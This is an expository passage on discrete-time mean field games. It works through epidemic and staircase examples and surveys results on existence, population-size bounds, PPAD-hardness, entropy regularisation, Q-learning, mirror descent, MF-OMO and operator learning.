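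At each time t = 0, 1, …, T, an agent is in a state s from a finite set. Before time T, she also chooses an action a from another finite set. The transition kernel P(s′|s, a, m) is the probability that her next state is s′, given s, a and the population distribution m. She incurs a loss of L(s, a, m) at each time before T and G(s, m) at time T. Her policy π, the counterpart of a feedback control, gives the probability π_t(a|s) of each action at each time and state.

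Suppose she expects the flow m₀, …, m_T. Her value function follows from a backward calculation, the Bellman recursion, which starts from u_T(s) = G(s, m_T):

Q_t(s, a) = L(s, a, m_t) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a, m_t) u_{t+1}(s′),

u_t(s) = min over a of Q_t(s, a).

Q_t(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. A best response is any policy that uses only actions with the lowest Q. If everyone uses the policy π, the population moves according to

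m_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a m_t(s) π_t(a|s) P(s′|s, a, m_t).

The first calculation replaces the HJB equation and the second replaces the Fokker-Planck equation. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, a monograph by Guo and Laurière (November 2026), defines the equilibrium by the same two conditions as in continuous time, optimality and consistency. It also lets P and the costs depend on the joint distribution of states and actions, which covers games where agents react to others' actions.

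### One round in an epidemic

One of their examples has only two states, susceptible and infected. Each week, a susceptible person either goes out or stays home. Staying home is safe but has a cost of 0.45, and going out leads to infection with probability 0.8 times the infected share of the population. An infected person incurs a cost of 1 per week and recovers with probability 0.4. The numbers here are chosen for easy arithmetic. Half the population is infected at the start, and the game ends in week 2.

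Suppose people expect everyone to go out. The infected share then stays at 0.5, because as many people recover as become infected, and going out carries a risk of 0.4. The backward calculation gives these expected costs:

| Week | Susceptible, goes out | Susceptible, stays home | Infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.60 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 2.12 |

The 0.88, for example, is 0.4 × 1.60 + 0.6 × 0.40. Infected people always go out, since staying home would not help them recover. The best response for susceptible people is to stay home in week 0 and go out in week 1.

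If everyone does this, nobody becomes infected in week 0, and the infected share falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. In week 1 the risk of going out is 0.24, and the share rises to 0.348. A second backward calculation with this new flow gives the same policy, so the policy is an equilibrium.

The standard measure of how far a policy is from equilibrium is its exploitability,

J(π; m^π) − min over π′ of J(π′; m^π),

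where m^π is the flow that results when everyone uses π. It is the most that a single agent could save on average by switching to another policy. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive otherwise. If everyone always goes out, the susceptible half of the population could save 0.03 each by staying home in week 0, so the exploitability is 0.015.

### Existence without derivatives

Many of the difficulties with general dynamics came from derivatives: kinks in u, noise in only some directions, jumps and walls. In a finite discrete-time game, all of these are just entries in P. Guo and Laurière prove that an equilibrium exists whenever P and the costs are continuous in the population distribution. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which applies because agents may randomise between equally good actions.

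The fixed-point problem remains in discrete time, with the same difficulties. Guo and Laurière also state a version of the composite gain theorem. With two states, two actions, T = 10 and a kernel that does not depend on the population, its bound for the step from policies to flows is 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰, or about 1.4 million. For the theorem to apply, best responses would have to be almost completely insensitive to the flow. With finitely many actions, the best response usually jumps from one action to another as the flow changes, so the theorem covers little beyond games where one action is always best.

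Their uniqueness theorem requires a strict form of Lasry-Lions monotonicity and a kernel that does not depend on the population. The epidemic shows why the condition on the kernel matters. If staying home costs 0.5 instead of 0.45, the game has three equilibria. In the first, everyone goes out in week 0, and going out costs 0.88 while staying home costs 0.90. In the second, all susceptible people stay home, which lowers the infected share, and going out costs 0.784 while staying home costs 0.74. In the third, 69 per cent of susceptible people go out. Nobody's cost depends directly on the population, but when others stay home, the next week is safer for those who are still healthy, so avoiding infection now is more worthwhile.

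*Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost* (Saldi, Başar and Raginsky, 2016) gives the main early result for infinite state spaces. The state space can be any locally compact Polish space, such as a finite set, the line or the plane. Agents choose actions from a compact set and discount future costs over an infinite horizon. The population can affect both costs and transitions. Costs can be unbounded as long as discounting outweighs their fastest possible growth.

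The proof uses flows that record states and actions together. It maps each expected flow ν to the set of flows in which agents take only actions that are optimal against ν, and the distribution of states at each time is the one that P produces from ν one step earlier. Averages of flows in this set are also in it, so the set is convex. Most of the proof shows that the map from ν to this set has a closed graph. Kakutani's theorem then gives a ν that belongs to its own set, and the share of agents in state s who take action a under this ν gives the equilibrium policy.

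Saldi and colleagues also prove that this policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium for all sufficiently large N, among policies that use only the agent's own state, but they give no rate at which ε shrinks as N grows. They assume that small changes in the population have uniformly small effects on P and the costs, and that the equilibrium policy varies continuously with the state. Like H6 in the 2006 theorem, the last assumption concerns the solution rather than the model's data. It always holds with finitely many states, but it may fail when the states form a line and agents on either side of a point head for different exits.

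They said they did this work because there were few results in discrete time. Most earlier papers had assumed a finite or countable state space and had let the population affect only the costs. Saldi and colleagues add that no general existence theory covered finite games in which each agent sees her own state and the empirical distribution.

Discrete-time games with a continuum of players predate the founding papers on mean field games. Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal studied them in 1988 as anonymous sequential games, and Saldi and colleagues adopt their proof technique. In the 2000s, Gabriel Weintraub, Lanier Benkard and Benjamin Van Roy introduced oblivious equilibrium for industries with many firms, where each firm considers only its own state and the industry's long-run average state.

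### How large the population has to be

The error bound in the 2006 ε-Nash theorem grows exponentially with the horizon. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, show that in discrete time this growth is sometimes unavoidable. Let H be the number of time steps, and let L now denote the factor by which one step can enlarge the difference between two populations that use the same policy. If N agents use the mean field policy, one of them can gain at most a constant times

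H²(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) / √N.

If P does not depend on the population, L is at most 1 and the bound is H³/√N. Doubling the horizon then requires 64 times as many agents for the same guarantee. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially in H.

For the lower bound, Yardim and colleagues construct a game with six states and two actions. Half of the population starts on the left and half on the right, and in the only equilibrium every agent chooses between the actions at random. The kernel amplifies imbalances, so if slightly more than half of the agents are on one side, an even larger share is there two steps later.

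In an infinite population the split stays exactly even. With a million agents, chance makes it uneven by about 0.001 at the start, and the imbalance grows about fivefold every two steps. After roughly nine steps it is no longer small, and eventually all agents are on the same side. Choosing at random is then a poor policy. Unless N is at least of order 2^H, an agent can gain an amount proportional to H by deviating from it.

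In games without a deadline, this can make convergence very slow as the number of agents N grows. For some games with discount factor γ above 0.71, the possible gain is at least of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)). With γ = 0.9, halving this lower bound takes about 96 times as many agents.

### Why there is no fast general algorithm

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but does not provide an efficient way to find one. Search problems of this kind belong to a class called PPAD. Its defining problem uses a network in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a short program lists the neighbours of any node. Given one node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the path from the given node has to stop somewhere. But the network may have exponentially many nodes, so following the path may take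 exponentially long.

A PPAD-complete problem belongs to the class PPAD and is as hard as any other problem in it. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with arbitrary payoff tables is PPAD-complete, and researchers generally believe that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time. Yardim and colleagues prove that computing an equilibrium of a mean field game is also PPAD-complete, even with only two time steps and a kernel that does not depend on the population.

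Their simplest reduction turns a two-player game into a mean field game. In a penalty kick, for example, the kicker and the goalkeeper each choose left or right. The mean field version has a large population, half kickers and half goalkeepers. In the first step, each agent moves to the state for her chosen side. In the second, a kicker's loss is the fraction of goalkeepers who chose her side, and a goalkeeper's loss is the fraction of kickers who chose the other side. In a mean field equilibrium, no kicker can do better by switching sides given the goalkeepers' distribution, and no goalkeeper can do better given the kickers'. The two distributions are therefore a pair of mixed strategies in Nash equilibrium. The reduction works for any two payoff tables, so a fast algorithm for such mean field games would also solve every two-player game.

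Linear programming quickly solves two-player games like the penalty kick, where one side's gain is the other's loss. This property also makes the mean field game monotone, though not strictly. With general payoff tables, the Lasry-Lions integral can be positive or negative, so the game need not be monotone. Monotonicity, which first appeared as a condition for uniqueness, therefore also separates tractable games from hard ones here.

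In this reduction the costs are linear in m and the required accuracy is part of the input, so the result does not rule out an algorithm that is fast at moderate accuracy. If the costs also use maxima and minima, the problem is hard at a fixed accuracy, measured by exploitability relative to the number of states. In stationary games, which have no deadline and an unchanging population distribution, even finding a stable distribution for a given policy is PPAD-complete. All these results concern the worst case, and many particular games are easy, including the epidemic example.

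### Random choices and their bias

Repeated best responses can fail to converge even in very simple games. Suppose passengers choose between two staircases. If a share p takes the near one, each person's cost is 2p on the near staircase and 2(1 − p) + 0.4 on the far one. In equilibrium p = 0.6, and both staircases cost 1.2. But if people expect more than 60 per cent to take the near staircase, everyone's best response is the far one, and in the next round everyone switches back.

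Entropy regularisation removes the jump by rewarding agents for randomising. It subtracts τ times the entropy −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s) from the cost, where τ is the temperature. The best response is then the softmax policy, which is unique and smooth and gives each action a probability proportional to e^(−Q(s,a)/τ).

For the staircases, the regularised equilibrium solves p = 1/(1 + e^((4p − 2.4)/τ)).

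| Temperature τ | Share on near staircase | Exploitability in the original game | Factor on small errors per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.124 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.090 | −0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.058 | −1.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.591 | 0.015 | −9.67 |

At high temperatures the loop converges to the wrong answer, because too many people take the worse staircase at random. Lowering the temperature makes the answer nearly right but causes the loop to diverge. Damping helps the loop converge. At τ = 0.1, moving only a tenth of the way to the new result changes the factor from −9.67 to −0.07.

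Eich, Fabian and colleagues (2026), in *Approximately Solving Continuous-Time Mean Field Games with Finite State Spaces*, find the same trade-off when agents jump between finitely many states in continuous time. Let Q_t(s, a) now be the running cost plus the expected rate of change of u due to jumps. The regularised HJB equation is then an ordinary differential equation for each state:

−du_t(s)/dt = −τ log Σ_a e^(−Q_t(s,a)/τ).

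As τ → 0, the right side approaches the minimum of Q. Eich and colleagues prove that a regularised equilibrium exists for every τ > 0 if the jump rates and rewards are Lipschitz, and that the loop converges if τ is large enough.

In one of their experiments, where agents choose between left and right, the plain loop converged at τ = 1 but oscillated at τ = 0.1, while a version that averaged successive flows with fixed weights converged at both. On a randomly generated game, the averaged version converged for τ as low as 0.002 but failed at 0.001. In an epidemic game, higher temperatures left more of the population infected. An agency that used the regularised equilibrium as a forecast would therefore overestimate infections if people optimised without randomising.

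### Learning when the kernel is unknown

All the calculations so far use P. In Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, an agent learns Q from experience instead. Suppose there is no deadline and a discount factor γ. Each time she takes action a in state s, pays the cost L and arrives in s′, she updates

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ L + γ min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

The bracket is a noisy estimate of the cost of taking action a. With a small step size η, the noise averages out over many updates. For a fixed population, Q converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably.

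In a mean field game, the Q-function an agent learns is correct only for the population it was learned against. When all agents switch to the new policy, the population changes and the Q-function becomes outdated. Existing methods therefore alternate between learning the Q-function and updating the population, or do both at different speeds, and their convergence proofs rely on contraction. These proofs also need regularisation because unregularised best responses change discontinuously with the population, so the methods converge to the biased equilibrium of the regularised game. Yardim and colleagues knew of no reinforcement learning algorithm with guarantees for stationary games that avoids this bias.

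The number of samples needed varies widely between algorithms. According to a survey of earlier results, the sample bound for Berkay Anahtarci and colleagues' regularised Q-learning grows like ε^(−4k) for k actions and accuracy ε. With two actions, halving ε takes 256 times as many samples. For the same halving, a later method that learns along a single path needs 16 times as many, and one that learns directly in the N-player game needs 4 times as many.

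These three results also assume that, under any fixed policy, the population update is itself a contraction, so it can leave only one distribution unchanged. The epidemic violates this assumption. If everyone always goes out, the infected share changes from m to 1.4m − 0.8m² each week, so it stays the same both when nobody is infected and when half the population is.

### Online mirror descent

Online mirror descent uses softmax but does not have the same bias. In each round, it computes the Q-values of the current policy against the flow that this policy produces, adds them to a running total, and gives each action a probability proportional to e^(−η·total), where η is a step size. If an action costs slightly more than another in every round, the difference accumulates and the action's probability shrinks toward zero.

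On the staircases with η = 1, the share p starts at 0.5, rises to 0.599 after one round and reaches 0.600 after two. The difference between the totals stops changing only when both staircases have the same cost, so the method can settle at p = 0.6 but not at a biased value. The method oscillates if η is above about 2.1. If the cost of crowding and the extra cost of the far staircase were both ten times as large, the equilibrium would be the same, but the limit on η would be about 0.21.

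Researchers have proved that a version in which the totals change continuously converges under Lasry-Lions monotonicity if the kernel does not depend on the population. Guo and Laurière note that the version with discrete rounds needs its own analysis, including conditions on the step size.

They compared it with other methods on two crowd games. In the first, people have 20 time steps to move around a concert room of 15 × 15 cells, and they want to be near two points by the bottom wall. The second is a 7 × 7 maze with 10 time steps. The crowding penalty is a multiple of the logarithm of the density, and in some runs people also made an extra random move with probability 0.5 at each step. The methods used the exact P, so the errors come from the update rules, not from sampling.

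| Game | Weight on crowding | Random moves | Lowest exploitability after 1,000 rounds | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert room | 1 | no | 0.0077 | mirror descent, η = 0.1 |
| Concert room | 1 | yes | 0.00075 | mirror descent, η = 0.1 |
| Concert room | 10 | no | 0.53 | fictitious play with softmax |
| Concert room | 10 | yes | 0.17 | fictitious play |
| Maze | 1 | no | 0.045 | mirror descent, η = 0.1 |
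| Maze | 1 | yes | 0.000095 | mirror descent, η = 0.1 |

Each person in the concert room loses at least 14 per time step for distance from the two points, so an exploitability of 0.0077 over the whole game is very small. With the weight of 10, mirror descent with η = 0.1 remained far from equilibrium, as the staircase example would suggest, while η = 0.01 reached an exploitability of 0.66 without random moves and 0.48 with them. In the concert room with a weight of 1, plain best responses oscillated at high exploitability, with or without softmax. Noise lowered the best exploitability in all three pairs of runs, much as it made continuous-time games easier to solve.

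In one traffic game, drivers choose routes through a small road network and congestion delays them, so P depends on the population. For 50 drivers, 20 rounds of a standard algorithm for the finite-player game took about 120 seconds, while 20 rounds of mirror descent on the mean field game took 0.076 seconds. The two algorithms may not have reached the same accuracy, but the time for the mean field game barely changed with the number of drivers.

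### Minimising the errors directly

When P depends on the population, the convergence theorems for mirror descent and fictitious play do not apply. Another approach is to look for u and m together by optimisation. For given u and m, let

z_t(s, a) = L(s, a, m_t) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a, m_t) u_{t+1}(s′) − u_t(s).

If u is the value function, z is never negative and measures how much worse action a is than the best one. In equilibrium, everyone uses actions with z = 0. The method MF-OMO (mean-field occupation measure optimization) treats u, z and the joint distribution of states and actions as unknowns. It minimises the squared errors in the forward and backward equations plus the population average of z, summed over time. The minimum is zero exactly when an equilibrium exists, and any point where the objective is zero gives an equilibrium.

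The function is generally not convex, so a search can get stuck at a positive value, as expected for a PPAD-complete problem. Guo and Laurière show that if P and the costs are smooth and belong to a broad class of functions, gradient descent that starts close enough to an equilibrium drives the exploitability to zero. In an epidemic game with 50 time steps, MF-OMO with the optimiser Adam was the only method tested that reduced exploitability to under a hundredth of its initial value within the time allowed. The other methods included mirror descent and fictitious play.

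Starting the search from different points can also reveal different equilibria. In one game, a herd of animals chooses among five places, and staying with the herd is safest. The game has at least three equilibria, one for each of the three best places, where the whole herd gathers. For each equilibrium, 65 to 75 per cent of 20 searches that started very close to it also ended nearest to it. When the starting points could be much further away, only 25 to 45 per cent did.

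### Solving a family of games at once

All these algorithms must be rerun when the initial distribution or the costs change. Hofgard, Cohen and Laurière (2026), in *Operator Learning for Families of Finite-State Mean-Field Games*, train one neural network for a whole family of continuous-time games with finitely many states. The network takes the time, the initial distribution and the parameters of the terminal cost as inputs, and outputs the value function at that time. The optimal control follows from the differences in value between states. The master equation also covers all initial distributions, but only for one terminal cost.

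Hofgard and colleagues draw initial distributions and cost parameters at random, solve each game by alternating between the HJB and Fokker-Planck equations, and train the network to reproduce the solutions. They assume a unique optimal control and Lasry-Lions monotonicity, which ensures that each game has only one value function to learn.

With d states, k cost parameters and n training samples, they prove that the error on new games is at most of order n^(−1/(d+k+4)) log n. Halving this bound takes more than 500 times as many samples for three states and two parameters, and more than 65,000 times as many for ten states and two parameters. The network may learn much faster in practice than this worst-case bound suggests, and they report accurate results on a cybersecurity game and a high-dimensional quadratic game. However, the network can only be as accurate as its training data, and monotonicity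 alone does not make the alternating loop converge.
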